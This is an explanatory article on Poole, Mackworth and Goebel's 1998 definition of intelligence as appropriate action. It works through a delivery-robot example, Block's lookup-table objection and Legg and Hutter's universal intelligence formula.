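# Poole, Mackworth and Goebel's definition of intelligence as appropriate action (1998)

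## The 1998 textbook and why it defines intelligence by action

Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), in *Computational Intelligence*, defined an intelligent agent by what it does. David Poole and Alan Mackworth were computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, Randy Goebel was at the University of Alberta, and their book, subtitled *A Logical Approach*, is an introductory textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Oxford University Press published it in January 1998. An agent, in the authors' usage, is anything that acts in an environment. The environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on and observes, other agents included. An intelligent agent is one that acts intelligently, and for that it must meet four conditions:

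1. Its actions are appropriate for its circumstances and its goal.
2. It is flexible, both when its environment changes and when its goals do.
3. It learns from experience.
4. It makes appropriate choices "given perceptual limitations and finite computation".

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reprinted all four conditions, credited only to Poole, along with some seventy other definitions.

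Poole, Mackworth and Goebel deliberately left thought, consciousness, brains and programs out of their conditions. In 2010 Poole and Mackworth published a successor textbook, and in its opening section, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, they state the principle: "We judge an agent by its actions." They care about thinking only so far as it leads to better performance. Their definition is therefore behavioural, meaning that a system's intelligence depends on what it does, regardless of what happens inside it.

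### The agent as a black box

Poole and colleagues drew their agent as a black box, showing what goes in and what comes out but not what happens inside. The inputs are prior knowledge, past experiences, observations, and goals or values, and the output is action. The agent's actions change the environment, which supplies new observations, and the agent acts again.

The scheme is general enough to describe people as well as machines, and Poole and colleagues used a teacher and a medical doctor as examples in their lecture slides. The doctor's prior knowledge covers possible diseases and their causes, past experience covers how earlier treatments turned out, and observations include test results and what the patient reports. The doctor's goals are to remove disease, relieve pain, lengthen life and reduce costs. These goals can conflict, and an agent with several goals needs some way of weighing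 them, which is presumably why the authors labelled that input "goals/values".

The book's running example is a robot that delivers coffee and parcels to people around an office. *Online Slides* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 2002) lists the robot's inputs. Its prior knowledge is a map, a list of the objects it may meet and an account of its own capabilities. It has learned from past experience which actions are useful and how they affect its position. Its observations come from cameras, sonar and laser range finders. Its goals specify what to deliver and when, and include a trade-off between speed and safety.

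Suppose the robot has to bring coffee to Craig, a character in the slides. It works out where the coffee and Craig's office are and finds a path between them. If it has other errands, it plans them together. It can't see Craig, so it makes a default assumption about where he is, which it drops if the office is empty. If the shortest path runs past a staircase, the robot has to decide whether to go near the stairs. The slides give this decision as an example of a trade-off under uncertainty, and it depends on all four inputs. The map shows the staircase, and the sonar gives the distance to the edge. The robot knows from experience how far it tends to slip on this floor, and its goals determine how much a late coffee matters compared with a broken robot.

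If only the last of these changes, the right action may change too. A robot on an urgent errand could sensibly pass the stairs where a robot carrying Craig's coffee should go round. So an observer can't tell from the route alone whether the robot chose it intelligently. To judge an agent by its actions, one also has to know its goals and what information it had. Neither is always visible from outside, so the agent can't be treated entirely as a black box.

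Poole and colleagues treated two other imaginary systems the same way. A diagnostic assistant helps a person trace an electrical fault or an illness, and an "infobot" searches a computer network for information. Each faces a trade-off like the one at the staircase. The assistant must weigh repairing a part against replacing it, and the infobot must weigh the quality of its information against the cost of getting it. All three systems have to model their environment, infer its state from observations, decide what to do, and learn. The book starts with simple agents in simple, static environments and gradually makes both more complex.

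### Why judge by action?

Poole, Mackworth and Goebel wanted their field to be a science as well as a branch of engineering. In the preface they announced "a new science", with "a coherent, formal theory and a rambunctious experimental wing". The engineering goal was to specify methods for designing useful, intelligent artifacts. The scientific goal, which does most to shape the definition, was to understand the principles that make intelligent behaviour possible "in natural or artificial systems". A science that covers both dogs and computer programs needs to define intelligence by something they have in common, and both act. If the definition had relied on the workings of the human brain, it would have excluded machines. Defining intelligence as a kind of computation would have assumed that every intelligent animal computes, and in their 2010 textbook Poole and Mackworth still called it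 an open question whether all intelligent agents are computational.

The same concern led Poole, Mackworth and Goebel to call their book *Computational Intelligence*. They accepted that "artificial intelligence" was the established name of their field but thought it "a source of much confusion" (quoted in Duch, *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?*). "Artificial" can suggest a fake. In their example, an artificial pearl is not a real pearl, whereas a synthetic pearl is real, although it did not form in nature. They wanted to make intelligence that was real in the same sense. "Computational intelligence" avoids the suggestion of fakery and can include natural systems, which "artificial" excludes.

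Poole and Mackworth used a different example in 2010, in the section *Artificial and Natural Intelligence*. A bomb in the ocean could cause a tsunami that is artificial but real, whereas a tsunami in computer graphics is fake. Intelligence is arguably different, they wrote, because "acting intelligently is being intelligent," so nobody can fake it.

The comparison works as a warning about a misleading word, but it is weaker as an argument that machines can be intelligent. A sceptic can answer that a clever program is like the tsunami in computer graphics, which contains no water. The natural reply is that the coffee really arrives and the diagnosis really is correct, whatever produced them. That reply will satisfy only someone who already believes that intelligence lies in behaviour. The analogy explains Poole, Mackworth and Goebel's definition but can't establish it, as they acknowledge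 with the word "arguable".

The name "computational intelligence" did not work as Poole, Mackworth and Goebel had hoped, because another research community was using it for something else. Duch, a computer scientist who surveyed the journals and books with that name in their titles, complained that the change created "even greater confusion". The Computational Intelligence Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, covers neural networks, fuzzy systems (which work with degrees of truth) and evolutionary computation. One early definition that Duch quotes from the field admits only systems that deal with numerical data and do not use knowledge "in the AI sense", which would exclude nearly everything in a textbook built on logic and knowledge. In 2010 Poole and Mackworth went back to "artificial intelligence" for their title but kept the four conditions.

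Poole, Mackworth and Goebel drew their method from the history of flight. One way to learn about flying is to examine birds and copy their feathers and flapping wings. The other is to look for the principles that keep anything in the air. People who did this discovered aerodynamics, which explains the flight of both birds and aeroplanes. The authors concluded that the same function does not need the same structure. An aeroplane flies without feathers, and a machine might act intelligently without anything like a brain. If so, it is better to define intelligence by what an intelligent agent manages to do than by a list of the brain's parts.

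The comparison with flight is weak in one respect, because intelligence is harder to observe. People could agree on whether a machine had left the ground long before anyone understood aerodynamics, but recognizing intelligence depends on the four conditions. The example of flight also cannot show that intelligence can exist without the structure that produces it in animals. The way to find out is to build machines, as Poole, Mackworth and Goebel proposed to do.

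Judging intelligence by action also allowed Poole and colleagues to count organisations as intelligent agents, with ant colonies as the standard example. A single ant may not be very intelligent, but the colony finds food, exploits it efficiently and adapts when circumstances change. Similarly, companies develop and manufacture products that require more skill than any one employee could master. For example, no single person completely understands a modern computer, from the hardware to the software, yet organisations make them every day. Poole and Mackworth even called human society, viewed as one agent, "arguably the most intelligent agent known".

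Poole, Mackworth and Goebel took the example of a company as a sign that intelligence need not belong to a single brain. A reader who finds it absurd to call a company intelligent has a reason to reject their behavioural definition. The definition is also hard to apply to a company. The delivery robot's designer can write down its goal, but a company's shareholders, managers and staff want different things. Until someone decides which of these is the company's goal, nobody can check whether its actions are appropriate to it.

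### From action to logic

The book uses logic nearly throughout, as its subtitle indicates, although a book concerned only with behaviour could have used any method that produced it. Two hypotheses, which Poole and colleagues called central to the field, connect the focus on behaviour to the use of logic.

The symbol-system hypothesis, which goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, is that reasoning is symbol manipulation. A symbol here is a physical pattern, such as a written word or a mark in a computer's memory, and manipulating symbols means making new patterns out of old ones by rule. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel state the Church–Turing thesis, named after the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any symbol manipulation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on an endless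 tape, following a fixed table of instructions. Together, the hypothesis and the thesis imply that a computer can, in principle, do any reasoning. This holds only in principle because a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, whereas a robot in a corridor has limited memory and time. The fourth condition takes account of these limits.

Poole, Mackworth and Goebel use knowledge to connect the two hypotheses, which concern reasoning, to the definition, which concerns action. "Most common sense tasks rely on a lot of knowledge," they wrote in *Online Slides* (1999), and an agent needs a representation of its four inputs before it can use them. Logic provides one, with a precise language for stating assumptions about a world, a way of giving the symbols meaning, and procedures for deriving what follows.

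The delivery robot might store the fact that Craig's office is at the end of the corridor and the rule that people are in their offices unless there is evidence to the contrary. From these it derives that Craig is at the end of the corridor, and it sets off. If it then observes Craig in the kitchen, the rule no longer applies and the robot drops the conclusion. Each step turns some symbols into others. Because a computer is "simply a symbol-manipulation engine", as Poole, Mackworth and Goebel write in the preface, they could turn their theories directly into programs. They used Prolog, a programming language in which running a program amounts to proving something in a simple logic.

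Duch objected that Poole, Mackworth and Goebel set the broad goal of understanding intelligent behaviour in any system but pursued it only through reasoning and logic. Duch pointed out that symbols first have to come from perception, so a theory of intelligent agents needs pattern recognition. The objection has some force, and Poole, Mackworth and Goebel partly conceded it in their preface, since the book leaves out the details of computer vision and low-level robot control. But it has long chapters on uncertainty and learning, and a final one on robots that act in a changing world. Duch's complaint is also about the method, so someone could accept it in full and still keep all four conditions.

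Poole, Mackworth and Goebel named two rivals to their hypotheses. One was neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple numerical units. The other was reactive robots, like those Rodney Brooks developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, which link sensing closely to action and do without a detailed symbolic model of the world. The book's chapter on learning nonetheless includes a small neural network with a single hidden layer, and an appendix gives a program that trains it. AI researchers had once been less receptive. Mackworth later recalled, in a passage that Duch quotes, that in the field's early days they had attacked neural networks and even probability theory as pretenders, and wrote that the field could now focus "on problems, not on hammers".

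Neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems, and their success counts against the symbol-system hypothesis if a symbol must stand for a particular thing or property, as it does in logic. The hypothesis is compatible with that success if any 0 or 1 in a computer's memory counts as a symbol, but it then means only that intelligence can be digitised, as the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* notes. The textbook's definition doesn't depend on either reading, because it judges neural networks and logic programs alike by whether they meet its four conditions.

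Poole and Mackworth themselves seem to have weakened the link between intelligent agents and physical symbol systems. In the *Review* at the end of their first chapter in 2010, they wrote that an intelligent agent "is a physical symbol system". In the second edition's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, they kept the rest of that line, about manipulating symbols to determine what to do, but removed the mention of an intelligent agent.

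## What appropriate action, flexibility and learning require

Much of the definition depends on the word "appropriate", which Poole, Mackworth and Goebel left undefined. Newell and Simon had used the word in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), where they proposed that symbol systems are capable of general intelligent action. By this they meant action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, a system with that scope can produce behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapt to the demands of its surroundings, within limits of speed and complexity. This anticipates three of the 1998 conditions but omits learning. It is also more demanding in one way, because it covers any real situation, whereas Poole, Mackworth and Goebel required flexibility without saying how wide a range of situations an agent must cope with.

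James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined appropriate action in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991) as action that "increases the probability of success". Success here means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. That goal comes from outside the system, from designers and operators if it is a machine or from natural selection if it is an animal.

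### Good results and good bets

People call an action appropriate either because it turned out well or because it was the best choice given what the agent knew. The delivery robot at the staircase shows how much these two standards can differ. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 points and each minute taken subtracts 2. The stair route takes 2 minutes and the safe route takes 5. A fall scores −500 in total, including the lost delivery and the repairs.

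A robot that passes the stairs without falling scores 96, and a robot on the safe route scores 90. If the risk of a fall is 5%, the expected value of the stairs (the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability) is

0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × (−500) = 66.2

The safe route is better. It gives 90 points for certain, so over a hundred trips the careful robot would collect 9,000, while the reckless robot that takes the stairs would collect 6,620 on average. But the reckless robot scores higher on 95 trips out of 100, so anyone who judged each trip by its result would nearly always prefer it.

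Poole and Mackworth's writing supports both ways of judging. In the 2023 version of *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* they say that agents with the same effect in the world "are equally good", which suggests judging by results. But their treatment of decisions relies on expected value, which they call "expected utility". The 2017 edition of their successor textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has its own version of the staircase in the section *One-Off Decisions*. The robot there can also wear pads, which make a fall less damaging but add weight. Two routes, with or without pads, and with or without an accident, make eight possible outcomes. Poole and Mackworth score each outcome by comparing it with a gamble. An outcome scores 35 out of 100 if the agent would be equally happy with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. The robot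 should then pick the combination of route and pads with the highest expected utility.

Expected value also fits the 1998 definition better than actual results do. The definition's fourth condition calls for appropriate choices given the agent's limited perception, and no agent can base its choices on results it cannot foresee. But this standard is too lenient toward a badly informed agent. A robot that mistakes a staircase for a ramp may be choosing the action with the highest expected value, given its beliefs, when it drives over the edge. The definition needs another condition to count against such a robot, and the requirement to learn from experience partly does this.

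### Changing the risk and the goal

In this example, circumstances affect the choice mainly by changing the risk of a fall. The stairs become the better route once that risk drops below about 1%, as it might when the floor is dry. The goal determines how much delay matters. If an errand is urgent and each minute carries a penalty of 15, the stairs are better even at a 5% risk.

| Cost per minute | Risk of a fall | Stairs | Safe route |
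|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 66.2 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 93.0 | 90 |
| 15 | 5% | 41.5 | 25 |

The urgent errand also shows a gap in Albus's definition, which considers the probability of success but not how good the success or how bad the failure would be. If success means that the coffee arrives, the safe route is more likely to succeed (100% against 95%), although it is worth less. If success means that the coffee arrives within three minutes, only the stairs can succeed, so they are the right choice by his definition however bad a fall would be. Albus's full model of an intelligent system has a component for value judgments, but his definition doesn't mention it.

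A robot with the fixed rule "never go near the stairs" would act appropriately on most days. The rule fails when the floor is dry or the errand is urgent, and the flexibility condition is meant to address such cases. To cope with a new environment, the robot has to base its choice on the risk. To cope with a new goal, it needs some way of receiving the goal, such as an instruction about urgency, instead of having one built into its rules. Engineers often build systems that can do one but not the other. For example, a chess program may be able to respond to any move its opponent makes but be unable to play for a draw on request.

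Somebody has to supply the 5% chance of a fall, and the robot can correct it by learning. Suppose the robot starts with that estimate and gives it as much weight as a record of 20 trips with one fall. It would need 80 more trips past the stairs without a fall to bring the estimate down to 1 in 100, where the stairs become marginally better. But a robot that always takes the route with the higher expected value will keep to the safe one on ordinary errands, so it will never find out from them that the stairs are less dangerous than it thought. To learn from experience, an agent therefore sometimes has to choose an action that looks slightly worse at the time. The robot could make trial runs past the stairs, each of which at first loses it 23.8 points on average. It could also learn from urgent errands, when it takes the stairs anyway, or from how much it slips elsewhere in the building.

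Albus did not think an agent had to learn to be intelligent. He wrote that learning makes an agent more intelligent, but that many animals behave intelligently by instinct alone. The robot example partly supports him. If the designer had measured the risk correctly and stored the answer, the robot would behave from its first day as the experienced robot does after months of work. The two would differ only when something happened that the designer did not foresee, such as a new floor polish. Legg and Hutter accordingly treat learning as implicit in the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel listed learning separately, so their definition requires it even of an agent whose world never changes.

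That requirement seems too strict for such an agent, but few real agents have such a world. Learning can't do everything, either. In 2023 Poole and Mackworth thought it very unlikely that anyone could build an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns everything, particularly for tasks that don't repeat. It would be expensive, for example, to let a robot learn from experience that falling downstairs is bad.

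### What Poole and Mackworth changed

The four conditions hardly changed in 2010. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* has "goals" where the 1998 book had "goal", and it specifies the limits: an agent typically can't observe the state of the world directly, has a finite memory and doesn't have unlimited time. In the 2017 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth expanded the condition of appropriate action to include "taking into account the short-term and long-term consequences of its actions".

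This adds little to an expected-value calculation, because the −500 for a fall already covers the repairs and any later deliveries the robot misses. It does rule out an agent that judges its actions only by the next few minutes. The phrase "taking into account" is also slightly at odds with a behavioural definition, because it describes how the agent decides, while an observer sees only whether the agent's actions lead to good consequences in the long run.

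The 2023 edition made larger changes. Poole and Mackworth now call intelligence "a matter of degree" and list aspects that contribute to it, whereas they had earlier listed what must hold when an agent acts intelligently. The list still has four items, including learning and flexibility. Resource limits are no longer a separate item, and an agent's action must instead be appropriate for its circumstances, its goals and its "perceptual and computational limitations". Consequences are now a separate item, which includes "the effects on society and the environment", where "environment" presumably has its everyday meaning of the natural world.

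The 1998 list set no threshold for how flexible an agent must be or how much it must learn. Treating intelligence as a matter of degree removes the need for one. Albus had already allowed for degrees of intelligence, which he thought depended on a system's computing power, its algorithms, and the information and values in its memory.

The mention of society in the 2023 wording does not make the definition even partly ethical if predicting an effect is enough to count as taking it into account. A company might work out how many people its factory will make ill, estimate the compensation and carry on. Poole and Mackworth give a similar example in *One-Off Decisions*. They write that one may hope decisions about aircraft maintenance aim to minimise accidents, but often the aim is to maximise a company's profit, and accidents are simply costs. Such a company still takes deaths into account.

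The phrase can also mean that the agent should give the harm some weight for its own sake. The definition would then be partly ethical, and a ruthless company would be less intelligent than a considerate one that was equally good at getting what it wanted. Poole and Mackworth may have meant something like this, because "short-term and long-term consequences" already covers effects on society, and mentioning them separately is redundant unless they matter in some special way.

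The rest of the book has a similar emphasis. Every chapter of the 2023 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* closes with a section on social impact, whereas earlier editions dealt with such questions in a section near the end, *Social and Ethical Consequences*. In their slides on the *Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Poole and Mackworth distinguish morals, which guide an individual's sense of right and wrong, from ethical principles, which apply to a community, an organisation or a profession. The definition emphasises ethics but does not name any principle that an agent must follow. Whether it has ethical content depends on how one reads "takes into account".

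An agent with harmful goals can satisfy the 1998 definition, because its actions have to suit only its own circumstances and goal. A well-planned poisoning could therefore count as appropriate, though few people would call it that in everyday speech, where the word often implies approval. In *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 1.1* (2010), Poole and Mackworth listed Al Qaeda as an example of an agent, along with Microsoft and the Government of Canada. Being an agent does not necessarily make it intelligent, but none of the definition's four conditions would exclude it because of its aims. Albus likewise counted the intelligent use of aggression and deception among the advantages that intelligence gives an animal. A definition that excluded harmful agents would be of little use to anyone worried about them, since choosing actions well is part of what makes an opponent dangerous.

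### A thermostat and an ant colony

Poole and Mackworth count a thermostat as an agent. It acts appropriately when it turns on the heating in a cold room, and it is slightly flexible because it responds to changes in the weather and anyone can change its goal by turning the dial. If someone leaves a window open, it keeps the heating on while the warm air escapes. An ordinary thermostat does not learn, so it does not meet the 1998 definition. Albus, who did not require learning, put the thermostat at the bottom of his range of intelligent systems. It could also have a very low degree of intelligence under the 2023 wording.

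Some thermostats learn when the occupants are usually at home. Such a device seems to meet all four of the 1998 conditions: it acts appropriately, adapts to a new household or setting, learns from experience, and does all this with a cheap sensor and a small chip. Either it is intelligent, or the conditions need to include some minimum breadth that Poole, Mackworth and Goebel did not state.

An ant colony does better on breadth, but it is harder to say what learning means for a colony. In many species, ants that find food lay a scent trail on the way home, other ants follow and strengthen it, and the trail fades when the food runs out. The colony's behaviour depends on its past experience, even if no single ant remembers anything. The record of that experience is on the ground, which would normally count as part of the environment. One can treat the trail as part of the colony or say that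 the colony learns by changing its surroundings, and both descriptions fit the behaviour.

Flexibility to changing goals is harder to judge. A colony can switch from foraging to defending the nest, but both serve survival and reproduction, and nobody can give it a different ultimate goal to see how it responds. The 1998 definition doesn't specify whether a change of subgoal is enough. If it isn't, most animals don't meet this requirement either.

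### Block's table of stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives an example designed to defeat all behavioural definitions of intelligence. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which the machine's side is sensible, and storing them all. When the judge types a sentence, the machine looks up the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

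The machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed. Block nonetheless thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Block extends the argument from conversation to action. If senses deliver information in small but finite steps, a robot could store a response to every possible sequence of sensations. It would look up each response and so do everything a person can do. Block concludes from this that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he calls psychologism.

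The table does well on the first three of the 1998 conditions. Its answers are appropriate because the programmers chose appropriate ones, and it copes with any change of subject. It also seems to learn. If the judge says her name is Ada and asks what it is half an hour later, the machine answers correctly, because the programmers stored only conversations in which it does. Inside the machine, only its place in the table has changed. Someone who judges by action alone has to accept this as learning from experience. Albus would not have to, because he defined learning as moving information from short-term to long-term memory and behaving differently as a result.

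Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, accept the consequence. They admit that Block's argument challenges any test of external behaviour, including their own, but answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. This position is consistent and suits people who want to build useful machines, but it is a weaker answer to Block, who could agree that the table would be extremely useful and still deny that it was intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

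The fourth condition suggests a different answer, that no real agent could hold the table. Block assumes 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The limits of real machines rule out such a table, but the phrase "finite computation", taken literally, does not, because the table is still finite.

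Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, not buildable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, in which case the table could fit inside a head. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed to him that an intelligent system must also avoid exponential growth in search, where each further step multiplies the work. Block answers that this is already a condition on what happens inside the system, so accepting it means conceding his main point. Some efficient version of the table may also meet the condition if the system only has to postpone this growth for long enough, while human beings may fail it if the system has to avoid the growth entirely.

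Block also calls the amendment ad hoc, but this charge does not apply to the 1998 definition. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel were describing agents that have to act in the real world with limited senses and limited time, so they had reason to mention those limits even if no one had thought of the table. The charge of conceding psychologism applies only in part. A limit on memory or time concerns the inside of a machine, but it does not prescribe a method, and an observer can check it by measuring the machine's size and timing its responses. Block's appeal to logical possibility is harder to dismiss. It defeats the 1998 definition if that definition is meant to hold in every conceivable world. The definition survives as a working definition for a science of real agents, although someone who shares Block's intuition will say that it picks out intelligent agents without explaining what makes them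 intelligent. Whether resource limits belong in a definition at all is also disputed.

### A language model with fixed weights

A present-day language-model agent consists of a neural network trained on text, together with software that lets it run programs, search for information and read and write files. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed once the agent is in use, so the network, like Block's machine, applies one unchanging procedure to whatever has been said so far. But even a trillion weights are far too few to store an answer for each of 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, so the network has to compute its replies.

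The agent is impressively flexible by the standards of 1998. A user can change its goal with a sentence, and it can move from repairing a program to planning a journey without anyone rebuilding it. How appropriately it acts varies more from task to task, and acting appropriately includes holding back. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* discusses a test proposed by the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, in which a machine works in a human team over a long period, and notes that an equal team member must know when to ask questions and when not to act.

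Learning is the disputed condition. Within a task, the agent can learn from its context, the text currently available to it, which researchers call in-context learning. If a command fails, the error message becomes part of that text and the agent tries something else. Judged by behaviour, this is learning from experience, but it lasts only as long as the context. It would not count under Albus's definition, because the agent stores nothing in long-term memory.

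Many agents now also save notes and read them in later sessions. If the notes count as part of the agent, an agent that avoids a mistake it recorded yesterday also meets Albus's definition. As with the ant trail, the system changes through its files while the network stays the same. But the agent has to find the right note, and Poole and Mackworth point out that language can't effectively convey some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. A delivery robot could write down that the third-floor corridor is slippery, but improving its balance would probably require changing its weights.

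Research on continual learning aims for that kind of change by letting a network keep adjusting its weights while in use. A long-standing difficulty is that training on new material can damage what the network learned earlier. Developers more often gather new data and train a new version. If a company and its models are viewed as one agent, that agent learns from experience even if each released model does not.

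## Legg and Hutter's use of the definition and the dispute over resource limits

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter are the best-known critics of the fourth condition. In 2007, while working at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland, they published two papers that quote the 1998 definition but do not build on it.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter listed Poole, Mackworth and Goebel's definition among 18 from AI researchers. They drew three common features from the whole collection: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The sentence doesn't mention limits on perception or computation,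 although several definitions in the collection do.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter derived the same sentence from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by individual psychologists. They quoted Poole only later, in a group of four definitions that stress efficiency. The other three come from Newell and Simon, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang. The 1998 definition is therefore a point of comparison in the paper, not a stated source. The dates also support this, because Legg and Hutter had already used the sentence word for word in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), after reviewing six definitions of human intelligence, so the larger collection could only confirm it.

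### From a sentence to a formula

Poole, Mackworth and Goebel did not say how to measure appropriate action. Legg and Hutter did. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent p is

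Υ(p) = Σ 2<sup>−K(m)</sup> × V(p, m)

The sum runs over every computable environment m, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V(p, m) is p's expected total reward in m. K(m) is the Kolmogorov complexity of m, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of m on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit in K(m) halves the weight of m in the sum.

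Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Their example is an intelligence-test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. But nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weight, so a critic has to propose another weighting or do without an average.

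AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised a few years earlier, gets the highest possible score and so serves as an upper limit on intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over all of them. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can calculate K for every environment.

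The four conditions of 1998 correspond to the formula as follows:

| 1998 condition | Counterpart in the formula |
|---|---|
| Appropriate action | V, the expected reward; the environment supplies both the circumstances and the goal |
| Flexibility | The sum over all computable environments |
| Learning from experience | Implied, because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in |
| Good choices under limits | None for computation, memory or time |

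Limited perception partly survives, since the agent sees only the observations it receives. The treatment of goals changes more than the table shows. In the 1998 scheme a goal is one of the agent's inputs, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent has to work out from its rewards what to do. In their framework, if someone tells the delivery robot that an errand is urgent, the words are another observation whose meaning the robot has to learn.

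Narrow agents score very low on the sum. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue can only play chess, whereas the basic program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

As with the robot's staircase, Legg and Hutter had to decide whether to judge an agent by its results or by whether its choices were reasonable given what it knew. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Every "Yes" wins a note until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says it. Legg and Hutter consider "Yes" the intelligent answer even then, because the player has no reason to expect the gun. An agent that says "Yes" scores badly in this environment but should still score better overall, because games in which "Yes" keeps winning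 are simpler and so count for more in the total.

### How the reference machine affects the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 and B with a complexity of 3. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B, and a generalist scores 0.7 in A and 0.9 in B.

Specialist: 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.25

Generalist: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.2875

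The generalist is more intelligent. On a different reference machine, though, the shortest program for B might be 5 bits long. The weight of B would then drop to 1/32 and the generalist's score to about 0.203. The specialist would still score 0.25, so it would now rank higher, although neither agent's behavior has changed. Just one extra bit would also reverse the order, since it would lower the generalist's score to about 0.231.

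Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking. They took some reassurance from a theorem that complexity measured on two machines can differ by at most a fixed number of bits. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes an intelligence test based on language models, notes that this number is as large as the code for an interpreter that lets one machine simulate the other. Even if the interpreter takes only 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

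Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that unless the choice of reference machine is restricted, it can change an agent's score almost without limit. For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also showed that AIXI can score close to zero if it is designed for one machine and scored with another. The second machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment where the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum.

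A poorly chosen machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly. Leike and Hutter describe one that leads AIXI to assign a high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from a given routine. AIXI then follows the routine as long as the routine's expected reward stays above some minimum. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

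Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. One could require that a standard machine be able to imitate the reference machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and twelve co-authors, including Legg and Hutter, concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They still use the formula to explain what they mean by more and less intelligent systems, but write that their use of it is "not literal".

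The 1998 definition has no weights, so it doesn't have this problem, but it also provides no way to judge whether the specialist or the generalist is more intelligent.

### Are resource limits superfluous or wrong?

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to put resource limits in a definition of intelligence. If limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has limits and the definition need not mention them. They think the mention is "perhaps" superfluous in the 1998 definition and those of Newell and Simon and of Kurzweil. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent.

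Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it requires. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people wouldn't consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

The objection that resource limits are unnecessary is plausible for real agents that act in real time. If a robot thinks for too long before delivering coffee, the coffee gets cold, so its results suffer whether or not the definition mentions time. But the formula does not account for this delay. Agent and environment take turns, so the agent can take any amount of time to choose its next action without losing reward.

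Suppose the delivery robot can use either of two planning programs. The quick one instantly finds a plan worth 85 points. The careful one finds a plan worth 90 but takes 10 minutes, and each minute of delay lowers the score by 2 points.

| Program | Environment waits | Clock runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 85 | 85 |
| Careful | 90 | 70 |

The careful program is better if the environment waits for it to finish and much worse if it doesn't. When the environment doesn't wait, the program is worth using only if it takes less than two and a half minutes. On a computer ten times as fast, it would take one minute and earn 88.

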